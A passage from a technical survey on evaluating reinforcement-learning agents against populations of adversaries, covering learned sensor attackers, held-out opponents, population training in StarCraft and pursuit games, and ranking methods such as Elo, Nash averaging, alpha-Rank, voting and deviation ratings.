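A learned attacker can also fail because of technical choices such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by using 2,328 attackers per agent. By their count, earlier work typically used 30 to 200. These are the same single-agent robot tests with distorted sensor readings as before, so any lesson applies to predators and prey only by analogy.

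The 2,328 attackers come from three methods. Robust SARSA trains a network to estimate the value of the robot's actions and uses it to choose the distortions. SA-RL trains a policy that chooses the distorted readings directly. PA-AD trains a policy that picks a bad action for the robot, then looks for a distortion that will make the robot take it. Andam and colleagues tried every combination in a grid of training settings, such as learning rates and how much the attacker explores:

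| Method | Settings in the grid | Attackers per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | 144 | 432 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 |

The totals correspond to three seeds per setting. Each attacker trained against its target agent, so the experiment tested whether a setting that produces a strong attacker against one agent also does so against another.

Andam and colleagues tested whether the same attack settings work best against different defences. They ran the 432 PA-AD settings against each of six defence methods and listed the strongest 5%, about 22 settings, for each defence. They then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share 11 settings have a similarity of 11/33, or 0.33, and two lists drawn at random would average about 0.03. They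 found low similarity between the defences and concluded that attackers need separate tuning for each one.

Low similarity can also arise by chance. If the best 100 settings were equally effective, the 22 that made the list would be a random selection, and two lists for the same defence would share only about five. Comparing lists from different attacker seeds against one defence would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance. A more informative test would take the best setting against one defence, use it against another, and measure how much less damage it does than the most damaging attacker for the second defence.

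The results on the simulated two-legged walker are stronger evidence that the choice of attacker matters. The scores below are the lowest returns that each attack method caused, for two defences. Advis is Andam and colleagues' own method, and PA-ATLA trains the robot together with an attacker of the PA-AD type:

| Defence | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
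| PA-ATLA | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |

A study that used only SA-RL would report PA-ATLA as more than twice as robust as Advis. One that used only Robust SARSA would report nearly the opposite, and one that used only PA-AD would find little difference between them. PA-ATLA is weakest here against a method it was not trained on, but on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, it scored lowest against SA-RL. It is therefore hard to know in advance which method a defence will handle worst.

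Andam and colleagues also tried to find strong attackers with less computation. They ran Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA with 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly chosen settings. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the full grid did, although larger searches came closer. The full evaluation of six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment, or around 36 minutes per attacker. That is practical for a small simulated robot, but probably not for a game in which each adversary takes hours to train.

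In a pursuit game, the corresponding step would be to vary the settings of the algorithm that trains the predators. Ten predators trained with different random seeds but the same default settings cover only one setting. It is an open question whether these settings matter as much for predators as they do for sensor attacks. Adding more adversaries also doesn't guarantee wider coverage, because all 2,328 attackers distort sensor readings and none of them pushes the robot or makes the floor slippery.

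### Held-out adversaries

A held-out adversary is one that played no part in training or selecting the defender. Without such adversaries, a good score may show only that the defender has learned to deal with particular opponents. Potteiger and colleagues, for instance, later trained KEEP against the learned attacker together with BLine and Meander. In the scenario with both new actions, its score against the learned attacker improved from −894.1 to −39.7, and the attacker no longer disrupted the server. Its scores against BLine and Meander fell only slightly, to −21.2 and −18.8.

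All three attackers in that test had taken part in the training, so the result shows only that KEEP can learn to stop this attacker without forgetting the scripted ones. KEEP might still fail to stop flooding and stealthy break-ins by an attacker that combines the same actions differently.

It is easier to overlook that the test adversaries were also used to select the policy. Andam and colleagues tried many training settings for each defence. They dropped the versions that performed poorly without an attack, tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers, and dropped the weak ones. They then ran the remaining versions against the full set of attackers, kept the best one, and reported its scores against those same attackers.

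Selecting the version that scores best against a set of attackers, then reporting that same score, makes the version look better than it is, for the same reason that the lowest of several noisy cells looks worse than it is. Running more episodes would reduce the measurement error but would not remove the advantage of a version that happens to suit these attackers. Andam and colleagues selected all their defences this way, so the comparison between defences is less biased than the individual scores, although a method with more versions to choose from gains more.

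A study should choose the defender using one group of adversaries and report its score against another. Closely related adversaries should go in the same group. If a study uses five seeds of a predator algorithm to choose the prey and five more seeds of the same algorithm to test it, the test covers new predators but probably few new tactics. Holding out the whole algorithm is a harder test, and holding out adversaries with new actions is harder still. The right test depends on the claim the study is meant to support.

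### Training against one attacker or many

One response to overfitting is to train the agent against a population of adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) does this with RAP, which extends an earlier method, RARL. In RARL, an agent and one adversary take turns learning against each other. RAP replaces the single adversary with a population and draws one at random for each episode, so the agent can't specialize in one opponent.

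*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in StarCraft battles. The defender is a team of cooperating units, and an attacker can briefly force a unit to take the action the team's own network rates lowest. The attacker learns which unit to target and when, but it can attack only a fixed number of times per battle, between four and eight depending on the map.

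Yuan and colleagues also introduced a method called ROMANCE. It keeps an archive of attackers, because a team that trains only against the current ones may forget how to handle earlier kinds. ROMANCE is more likely to select the strongest attackers in the archive for training and improvement. A diversity reward encourages attackers to choose different units and moments to attack. ROMANCE adds a new attacker to the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one there. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random.

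All the teams use QMIX, a standard algorithm for training cooperating agents. The table gives their win rates in percent, averaged here over the six maps:

| Team | Attackers in training | No attack | Random attacks | Unseen learned attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | None | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| Random | Random attacks | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| RARL | One learned attacker | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| RAP | A population | 94 | 80 | 70 |
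| ROMANCE | A diverse population | 96 | 83 | 83 |

RARL teams win less often than plain QMIX teams when there is no attack or only a random one, but far more often against learned attackers. The reversal is most extreme on the 3m map, where plain QMIX wins 79% of battles under random attacks and RARL wins 68%. Against the unseen learned attackers, plain QMIX wins 21% and RARL wins 86%. If the teams were tested only with random attacks, training against a learned attacker would appear to have made them less robust.

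RAP averages 12 points more than RARL against the unseen learned attackers, which supports the idea that learning to resist one attacker gives incomplete protection against others. The evidence is indirect because the table does not include RARL's result against its own training attacker. Kazari and Dán made that comparison directly for Gen-Maxmin, whose team did much worse against the adversary from RAP's training than against its own. Training against a population isn't always necessary, though, since RARL did slightly better than RAP on the 3m map.

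ROMANCE's lead calls for more caution because the unseen attackers came from extra runs of its own attacker generator. These attackers were new to every team, but only ROMANCE's team had trained against others from the same generator. The comparison between RARL and RAP doesn't have this problem.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the number of forced actions per battle. On one map, they took teams trained with eight forced actions and tested them with between 6 and 14. From eight to 14, ROMANCE's win rate fell from 82% to 42%, RAP's from 64% to 14%, and RARL's from 56% to 19%. RAP lost its advantage over RARL, though both win rates varied so much between seeds that RARL's lead at 14 may be chance. Training against attackers that differed in their targets and timing did not prepare RAP for more frequent attacks.

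Attackers in a population can also behave alike. When Yuan and colleagues plotted the behaviour of attackers from ordinary population training, most fell into a few clusters, while ROMANCE's attackers spread out much more. On one map, the team trained with ROMANCE did worse when the weight on diversity was zero or near zero. But ROMANCE's attackers differ only in which unit they attack and when. They always force the action with the lowest estimated value, so the population includes no subtler kind of interference.

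### What to disclose about the population

Readers can interpret a claim of robustness only if they know which adversaries it covers. A report should give:

- the source of each adversary, meaning its script or its algorithm, reward, training settings, training length and seed;
- the defender it trained against, if any;
- what it can observe and do, including limits such as the number of forced actions per battle;
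- whether it helped to train the defender or to choose the defender's settings;
- how many adversaries the researchers trained, how many they dropped, and why;
- its result against a common reference, such as a hand-written defender;
- the defender's score against each adversary, and the ranking with each column left out.

The reference result matters because a weak adversary can make any defender look good. In Milani and colleagues' pursuit game, the fitted Q predators average at most 0.46 touches per episode against any kind of prey. Doing well against them is little evidence of robustness, yet a uniform average gives them the same weight as the MADDPG predators, which average at least 2.54 touches.

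In that game, the MAVIPER prey were touched the fewest times of the four kinds of tree prey, averaged over five predator teams. Their lead over the imitation prey came only from the results against the MADDPG team. That team seems to come from a single training run, and the prey networks that the trees learned to copy had trained against it.

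## Weighting adversaries when results form cycles or repeat

Near-duplicate adversaries count several times in a uniform mean, which can change the ranking of the defenders. In this invented example, the cells give the share of matches that each defender wins:

| Defender | A1 | A2 | Mean | Mean with A1 listed five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.767 |
| D2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.567 |

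With one column per adversary, the defenders tie. Suppose the researchers then train A1's algorithm with four more seeds, and all five policies play alike. Adding the four new columns puts D1 ahead by 0.2, although the defenders are the same and the table contains no new kind of opponent.

The uniform mean also ranks policies when the results have no consistent order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the results are intransitive, and any order of the three puts some policy above one that beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves have equal averages, but adding a second scissors player to the population gives rock the highest average.

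Predators don't play other predators, but a cycle can still run through the two lists of a rectangular table. The physical deception game from the ROMAX experiments contains one. These are the defending agents' rewards again, now with the defenders in the rows:

| Defending agents | MADDPG adversary | M3DDPG adversary | ROMAX adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.482 | 0.225 | 0.128 |
| M3DDPG | 0.248 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
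| ROMAX | 0.338 | 0.271 | 0.283 |

The M3DDPG adversary hurts the ROMAX agents most, and the M3DDPG agents do best against it. But the ROMAX adversary hurts the M3DDPG agents most, and the ROMAX agents do best against that one. Always switching to the best reply would therefore repeat this cycle forever.

### Why one rating per player cannot describe a cycle

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, give each player a single number. If A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

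1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

After a match, each player's Elo rating moves in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. The ratings settle where every player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. In rock-paper-scissors this happens when all three ratings are equal, so Elo predicts that paper beats rock half the time, when it always does. No other ratings would predict all three results correctly either, because rock would need a higher rating than scissors, scissors higher than paper, and paper higher than rock.

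Balduzzi and colleagues found the same failure among Go programs. They fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, including two versions of AlphaGo (one using its value network and one its policy network) and a program called Zen. These three form a cycle:

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
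| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension of Elo that Balduzzi and colleagues built to represent cycles.

Copies of a player also distort Elo ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have a rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C raises B's rating to +63 and lowers A's to −63.

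The distortion can occur without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three players predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to 63%, because most of A's and C's matches are now against B, and they do almost equally well in those.

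### Splitting results into a ranking part and a cyclic part

Balduzzi and colleagues measure how much of a round-robin a ranking can explain. They again convert each win probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, and A(i, j) stands for the log-odds that policy i beats policy j. Since one policy's win is the other's loss, A(j, i) = −A(i, j), and a matrix with this property is antisymmetric. Each policy's rating is the average of its row:

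r(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ A(i, j)

The ranking part of a result is the difference in ratings, r(i) − r(j), and the cyclic part is whatever remains. Here is an invented example with three policies, where a log-odds value of 4 means winning 98% of matches and a value of 1 means winning 73%:

| Match | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| B against C | +4 | +1 | +3 |
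| C against A | +1 | −2 | +3 |

The ratings are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. These alone predict that C beats A only 12% of the time, but it actually wins 73% of the time. The cyclic part adds the missing +3 to the log-odds, and is the same at every step round the loop. Elo can reproduce a table of win probabilities exactly only if the cyclic part is zero, meaning that the log-odds round every loop of three policies add up to zero.

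The extended Elo in the Go example approximates the cyclic part by giving each program two more numbers, c and d, and adding c(i)d(j) − d(i)c(j) to the difference in ratings. This reduced the prediction error (the square root of the summed squared errors) over all eight programs from 0.85 to 0.35. But Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of a program still affect these ratings.

In a rectangular table, row and column effects replace the ranking part, and the interaction replaces the cyclic part. But an interaction doesn't always mean a cycle. For example, the ROMAX pursuit table has interactions even though ROMAX prey outperform the other prey against every predator team.

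### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to stop copies from affecting the scores. It takes the adversaries' weights from a game between two imaginary players:

1. One player chooses a defender i and the other chooses an adversary j. The first player receives M(i, j) and the second pays it, so the game is zero-sum. If all the policies play one another, both players choose from the same list and the payoffs are log-odds.
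2. Both players may choose at random. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures, p over the defenders and q over the adversaries, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. Linear programming finds one efficiently.
3. If there are several equilibria, take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ w log w, where w stands for the weights. This is the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly.
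4. Score each defender by its average result against the adversary mixture, N(i) = Σⱼ q(j) M(i, j).

In the opening example, A2 holds both defenders to lower scores than A1 does, so the second player always chooses A2. The Nash scores are therefore 0.1 for D1 and 0.4 for D2. Listing A1 five times doesn't change these scores, because all five copies get a weight of zero. Copies of A2 would share its weight and also leave the scores the same.

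Copies of a player also share its weight when the results form a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues use three players, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. The equilibrium gives each player a weight of 1/3, and all three have a Nash score of zero. If a second copy of C is added, A and B keep their weights, each copy of C gets 1/6, and the Nash scores stay at zero. The plain average of the log-odds would put B at +1.15 and A at −1.15.

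For D1 and D2, the Nash score is simply the minimum of the row, because one adversary is the most damaging for both. The two measures differ in the physical deception game. The equilibrium there gives the M3DDPG adversary a weight of 0.434 and the ROMAX adversary 0.566. The MADDPG adversary gets nothing, since the ROMAX adversary hurts every kind of agent more. The M3DDPG agents' score is

0.434 × 0.467 + 0.566 × 0.133 = 0.278

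The ROMAX and M3DDPG agents tie at 0.278, and the MADDPG agents score 0.170. The tie is surprising because the ROMAX agents' minimum is 0.271 and the M3DDPG agents' is only 0.133. But each minimum is a defender's score against its own worst adversary, while Nash averaging scores every defender against the same mixture of adversaries.

Defenders with positive weight in the equilibrium must tie, because the first player would drop any that scored lower. Their weights can still differ widely. In this game, the first player chooses the ROMAX agents 97% of the time and the M3DDPG agents 3% of the time, which a table of Nash scores alone would not show.

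### Objections to Nash averaging

Lanctot and colleagues object that the equilibrium can give no weight to nearly all the data. They applied Nash averaging to eight learning agents on 54 Atari games, treating the games as adversaries. Four games received all the weight, and four agents tied for first place, including Rainbow, which came first under all nine voting methods they tried. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, two tasks received all the weight and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

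In general, unless the matrix contains exact ties, the equilibrium of such a game gives weight to equal numbers of defenders and adversaries, so a table with three defenders and 100 adversaries would use at most three columns. Balduzzi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers can add easy tasks or weak agents without affecting the result. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to find the hardest mixture. But the scores then include the measurement errors of those few columns, and the other 97 don't help average them out.

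Nash averaging protects against exact copies of an adversary, which researchers could remove by hand, better than against the noisy near-copies they have in practice. Five seeds of one adversary algorithm never have exactly the same measured results, and the second player will favour the seeds whose results happen to be lowest. Adding a column to the matrix can lower the value of the game (the payoff at equilibrium) but never raise it, so near-copies can add to the downward bias that Nash scores share with the minimum.

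A small change in the data can also shift the scores sharply. Suppose the ROMAX agents scored 0.285 against the M3DDPG adversary instead of 0.271, a change of less than one standard error. The ROMAX adversary would then be the most damaging for all three kinds of agent and would receive all the weight. The M3DDPG agents' Nash score would fall from 0.278 to 0.133, and they would no longer tie for first place.

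Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge such jumps and prove a weaker kind of stability, in which an equilibrium for slightly wrong data is still nearly an equilibrium for the correct data. In the physical deception game, the value moves only from 0.278 to 0.283. This stability helps little in ranking individual defenders, because the jump affects their scores and not the value. A sensible precaution is to resample the seeds, recompute the equilibrium each time and report the range of scores.

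The weighting also depends on which defenders are included. When Lanctot and colleagues added a random player and human scores to the eight Atari agents, the weight moved to four games, of which only Breakout had been in the earlier set. The human scores also replaced one of the agents that had tied for first.

Nash averaging also assumes an opponent who picks whatever hurts most. If match records show that five of six real opponents play like A1, then 0.767 and 0.567 are the right scores for D1 and D2, and the Nash scores of 0.1 and 0.4 describe a situation that rarely occurs. Lanctot and colleagues object on similar grounds to ignoring copies of tasks, because users then can't give an important task more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their method takes this control away from the user.

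Whether copies should count therefore depends on how they got into the table. If a column appears five times because training extra seeds took little compute, that count is no evidence of how often the policy will face that kind of opponent. The researcher can average those seeds into one column, then choose weights for the different kinds of adversary. This requires judging which adversaries are alike, but it uses all the data and makes the assumed mix of opponents explicit.

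### α-Rank and evolving populations

Omidshafiei and colleagues replaced the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Their method, α-Rank, has one population of defenders and one of adversaries. At first, all members of a population use the same policy. Occasionally, one member switches to a different policy, and others copy it if it does better. The new policy then either takes over its population or dies out before another one appears.

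If the newcomer's payoff exceeds the current policy's by Δ and the population has m members, the probability that it takes over is

(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if the payoffs are equal. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. When α is large, a better policy almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

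α-Rank treats each pair of one defender and one adversary as a state, so a three-by-three table has nine states. The takeover probabilities determine how often the populations move between states, and α-Rank scores each state by the long-run share of time they spend in it. A defender's share is the sum of the scores of the states that contain it. In rock-paper-scissors with a single population, each move gets a score of one third.

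The method handles cycles because populations that keep cycling through the same policies spend part of their time on each one. It uses each side's own payoffs, so the game need not be zero-sum. It also avoids searching for a Nash equilibrium, which can take impractically long in large general-sum games.

At large α, however, the method ignores the size of every difference. In the physical deception game, the M3DDPG adversary hurts the ROMAX agents by only 0.012 more than the ROMAX adversary does, yet this counts as much as any other improvement. Adding a copy of a player also changes the result. With a second scissors player in rock-paper-scissors, rock's share rises from 1/3 to 2/5 and paper's falls to 1/5.

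### Adversaries as voters

Lanctot and colleagues suggest borrowing from social choice theory, the study of voting. Each adversary becomes a voter that ranks the defenders by their results against it, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Copeland's rule, for example, scores each defender by the number of other defenders it outranks in a majority of the rankings. A defender that outranks all the others this way is a Condorcet winner.

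Unlike Nash averaging, voting does not require the columns to share a scale. When Lanctot and colleagues considered Nash averaging on raw Atari scores, they found that the skiing game would receive all the weight because its scores are large negative numbers. Voting also lets researchers count some adversaries as several votes. However, it ignores the size of a win, so a defender that leads narrowly in two columns beats one that leads by a wide margin in the third.

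Votes can form cycles too. If three adversaries rank the defenders D1-D2-D3, D2-D3-D1 and D3-D1-D2, each defender beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a rule that treats the vote margins as a zero-sum game and returns its equilibrium, which here gives each defender a probability of one third. They then remove the winners and repeat the calculation to sort the defenders into levels, with any cycle confined to one level.

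Clone-consistent voting rules, such as maximal lotteries, don't solve the problem of duplicate adversaries. Clone consistency concerns copies of candidates, which here are the defenders. Adversaries are the voters, so each copy adds a vote. In the opening example, A1 votes for D1 and A2 for D2, so five copies of A1 turn the tie into a five-to-one win for D1.

The methods differ clearly on the physical deception table. The next table gives the scores of the MADDPG, M3DDPG and ROMAX agents, in that order, for the original data and for two changed versions, one that lists the MADDPG adversary five times and one that raises the ROMAX agents' 0.271 to 0.285. For α-Rank, the adversary's payoff is the negative of the agents' reward, and α is very large.

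| Method | Original | MADDPG adversary listed five times | One cell raised by 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mean | 0.278 / 0.283 / 0.297 | 0.395 / 0.263 / 0.321 | 0.278 / 0.283 / 0.302 |
| Nash averaging | 0.170 / 0.278 / 0.278 | 0.170 / 0.278 / 0.278 | 0.128 / 0.133 / 0.283 |
| α-Rank | 6% / 40% / 54% | 12% / 32% / 57% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| Copeland's rule (rivals beaten) | 0 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 2 |

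The copies put the MADDPG agents first under both the mean and the vote, but they don't affect Nash averaging or change the order under α-Rank. The small change to one cell barely moves the mean and doesn't change the vote, but it greatly changes the results of Nash averaging and α-Rank. None of the four methods is robust to both changes, so the choice depends on whether duplicates or measurement errors are the greater risk in a particular table.

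A more recent method combines voting with an adversarial choice of columns. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives each Atari agent one of four grades on each game, based on its score quartile, so the games don't need a common scale. It then looks for an equilibrium between a player choosing agents and a player choosing games. The method still assumes that opponents are chosen to make the agent do badly, and the grades hide differences within a quartile.

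### Ratings that copies do not change

Copies can still affect Nash averaging because it picks the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) show in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this kind of entropy is sensitive to duplicates. If a player has two options, A and B, entropy is highest when each gets half the weight. With a second copy of B, entropy is highest when all three options get a third, so the two copies of B together get two-thirds.

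Copies of a policy can change Nash scores when there is more than one equilibrium. Suppose that policies A and B draw with each other and beat everyone else. Policy C loses to A by 1 and to B by 3 (in log-odds), while policy D loses to A by 3 and to B by 1. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. An even mixture gives C and D a score of −2 each. If a second copy of B joins, an even mixture of the three gives C −2.33 and D −1.67. A and B still score zero, so copies can reorder only the policies below the top.

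Liu and colleagues respond with affinity entropy, a new measure that treats similar options as one. They wanted a rating for language models that repeated prompts would not distort. In a simulation where they repeatedly added the new model with the highest Elo rating, the models came to specialise in the skills that the prompts over-represented. Selecting by their equilibrium rating preserved a wider range of skills. Researchers who choose defenders by mean score against a lopsided set of adversaries could likewise end up with defenders specialised against the over-represented adversaries.

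Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose an equilibrium at all. They present their method as the first rating for general-sum games with any number of players that copies cannot change. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of policies such that no player would gain by committing to one policy in advance. A policy's deviation rating is the expected gain from committing to it:

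rating of policy i = E[payoff from always playing i − payoff in the equilibrium]

The expectation is over the equilibrium distribution, and the rating is never above zero. The algorithm finds the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings that reach this limit, and repeats for the rest. Each step is a linear program. Many distributions may give the same ratings, but the ratings are unique. In the example with policies A to D, both C and D have a deviation rating of −2, with or without the second copy of B.

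Deviation ratings can be computed for the ROMAX pursuit table, which is general-sum and has separate lists of predators and prey. Because ROMAX predators and ROMAX prey dominate the alternatives, the only equilibrium pairs the two of them, and each rating is the loss from replacing one side:

| Algorithm | Predator total | Predator deviation rating | Prey total | Prey deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
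| MADDPG | 0.174 | −0.101 | −2.361 | −0.616 |
| M3DDPG | 0.514 | −0.175 | −2.047 | −0.459 |
| ROMAX | 1.120 | 0 | −1.173 | 0 |

M3DDPG predators have a much higher total than MADDPG predators but a lower deviation rating. The rating depends only on results against ROMAX prey, the one column in which M3DDPG predators do worse, and only by a borderline margin. As with Nash averaging, most of the table does not affect the ratings.

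The adversaries in a general-sum equilibrium pursue their own reward, which partly addresses the complaint that Nash averaging assumes malicious opponents. In Simple Tag, for example, a zero-sum analysis of the prey's reward would give weight to predators that herd the prey over the boundary, while a general-sum analysis would favour predator teams that touch the prey often.

Marris and colleagues tested whether their deviation ratings help to select good policies. They started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, both uniform averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to an equilibrium of the full game, but in a general-sum game, only deviation ratings did. The experiment covered just two games, so it is limited evidence that the theoretical advantage matters in practice.

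The methods differ in which tables they can handle:

| Method | Separate lists of defenders and adversaries | General-sum payoffs | Unchanged by copied adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mean | Yes | Yes, one side at a time | No |
| Elo | No | No | No |
| Nash averaging | Yes | No | Yes, if the equilibrium is unique |
| α-Rank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voting | Yes | Yes, one side at a time | No |
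| Deviation ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can still apply Nash averaging or voting to the defenders' payoffs in a general-sum table, but the result leaves out the adversaries' payoffs.

The guarantees in the last column cover exact copies, but real duplicates are only similar to each other. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a more realistic test for methods that rank agents. It adds eight near-copies to a set of eight agents, placing each one directly above or below its original in every task's ranking, and then checks the order of the original eight. A similar test for a cross-play matrix would add new seeds of one adversary algorithm at a time and check whether the defenders' ranking changes.

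## Testing against past and future opponents during training

A cross-play matrix can also track progress within a single training run. While two populations, such as prey and predators, train against each other, the researcher saves the best policy on each side at regular intervals. These checkpoints become the rows and columns of the matrix. With prey in the rows and predators in the columns, each diagonal entry pairs opponents from the same point in training.

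A training curve roughly shows the diagonal of the cross-play matrix. If the prey escape in 50% of episodes at both the first and the last checkpoint, either both sides have improved equally or neither has improved. Researchers call the first case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

Matches between checkpoints from different times can separate the two explanations. Suppose each side has four checkpoints, and the last prey escape from the first predators 80% of the time. The change along the diagonal then splits into two parts:

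M(4, 4) − M(1, 1) = [M(4, 1) − M(1, 1)] + [M(4, 4) − M(4, 1)] = 30 − 30 = 0

The first bracket compares two prey against the same predators, and the prey gained 30 points. The second compares two predator teams against the same prey, and the predators took 30 points back. If neither side had improved, both brackets would be zero.

### CIAO plots and master tournaments

In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced the CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponent") plot to test simulated pursuers and evaders. Their neural networks evolved, with the best networks of each generation producing mutated copies for the next. As Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) describe the method in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from each earlier one, and the plot shows the results as shaded cells.

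Floreano and Nolfi's master tournament, from 1997 and 1998, tests individuals against future opponents as well as past ones. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes it as a variation on the CIAO plot in which the best individual of each generation meets the best competitor from every generation. In their 1998 study of predator and prey robots, Nolfi and Floreano concluded that co-evolving populations can cycle between strategies that give only a temporary advantage.

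A CIAO plot for the prey fills the cells on and below the diagonal, and one for the predators fills those on and above it. Together, the two plots include every match in the master tournament. The full matrix allows more comparisons than either half. In the prey's plot, the first prey meet only the first predators, so one can compare them with the last prey only against those predators. In the full matrix, all the prey also face the final predators, which did not yet exist when most of the prey were training.

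### Steady progress, cycling and forgetting

The three invented matrices below give the percentage of episodes in which the prey escape. All three have the same flat diagonal. The first is a run in which both sides improve steadily:

| Steady progress | Predators 1 | Predators 2 | Predators 3 | Predators 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey 1 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Prey 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Prey 3 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
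| Prey 4 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Escape rates increase down each column because later prey are better, and decrease along each row because later predators are better. A shaded plot shows this as a smooth gradient from one corner to the opposite corner.

| Cycling | Predators 1 | Predators 2 | Predators 3 | Predators 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey 1 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Prey 2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
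| Prey 3 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Prey 4 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Here each new prey escapes from the previous predators 80% of the time, and each new predator team lets the previous prey escape only 20% of the time. Each side keeps improving against its latest opponent, but because the results are intransitive, checkpoint 4 performs the same as checkpoint 1. Equal values lie along diagonals, which appear as bands in a larger plot.

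| Forgetting | Predators 1 | Predators 2 | Predators 3 | Predators 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey 1 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Prey 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Prey 3 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Prey 4 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

The last matrix differs from the first in one cell. Prey 4 escape from predators 1 only 30% of the time, while prey 3 escaped 70% of the time. Testing against only the final predators would not reveal this drop, because the escape rates in the last column still rise from 20% to 50%.

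Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 CIAO plots in the literature. Eight showed a smooth gradation, four were nearly uniform, and none had regular bands. The other ten had what they call a tartan pattern, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. A rectangle appears when neither side changes its strategy for a while, and its edges mark when one of them does. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

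Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation on populations of rock-paper-scissors players. When each player was a set of three probabilities, one per move, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the plot had diagonal bands, which became clear after image processing. When the players were small programs that reacted to the opponent's moves, the populations cycled irregularly and the plot was tartan. It was also tartan when they switched off selection, so that the programs changed at random.

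A researcher could distinguish the last two cases by recording which moves each side favoured. In the irregular cycle, whenever one population's best player switched to rock, the other's switched to paper, whereas under random change the moves followed no such order. For a pursuit game, a researcher could similarly log when the prey start circling an obstacle and when the predators start splitting up.

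Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a cycle. If the researcher in the cycling example had saved only every third checkpoint, every cell would be 50 and the run would look stagnant. Averaging the matrices of several runs can also hide cycles, because the runs may be at different points in their cycles.

### The dominance tournament

A master tournament usually ranks each generation by how many opponents it beats. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, object that this count ignores which opponents those are. If strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A in a direct match.

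The example does not prove that B is better. If A and B are counted among each other's opponents, A loses only to B, while B loses to two strategies that A beats, so A has the better overall record. The objection matters when the aim is a sequence of strategies in which each one beats those before it, as Stanley and Miikkulainen wanted.

Their own game is a duel between two simulated robots that collect food and lose energy as they move. When the robots collide, the one with more energy wins. The two robots have the same abilities, so any network can play any other. The dominance tournament works as follows:

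1. In each generation, the best networks of the two populations play 288 games, made up of 144 arrangements of food played from both sides of the board. The winner is that generation's champion.
2. The first generation's champion becomes the first dominant strategy.
3. Each later champion plays 288 games against every dominant strategy found so far. It joins the list only if it wins more games than each of them, and it drops out at the first one it fails to beat.

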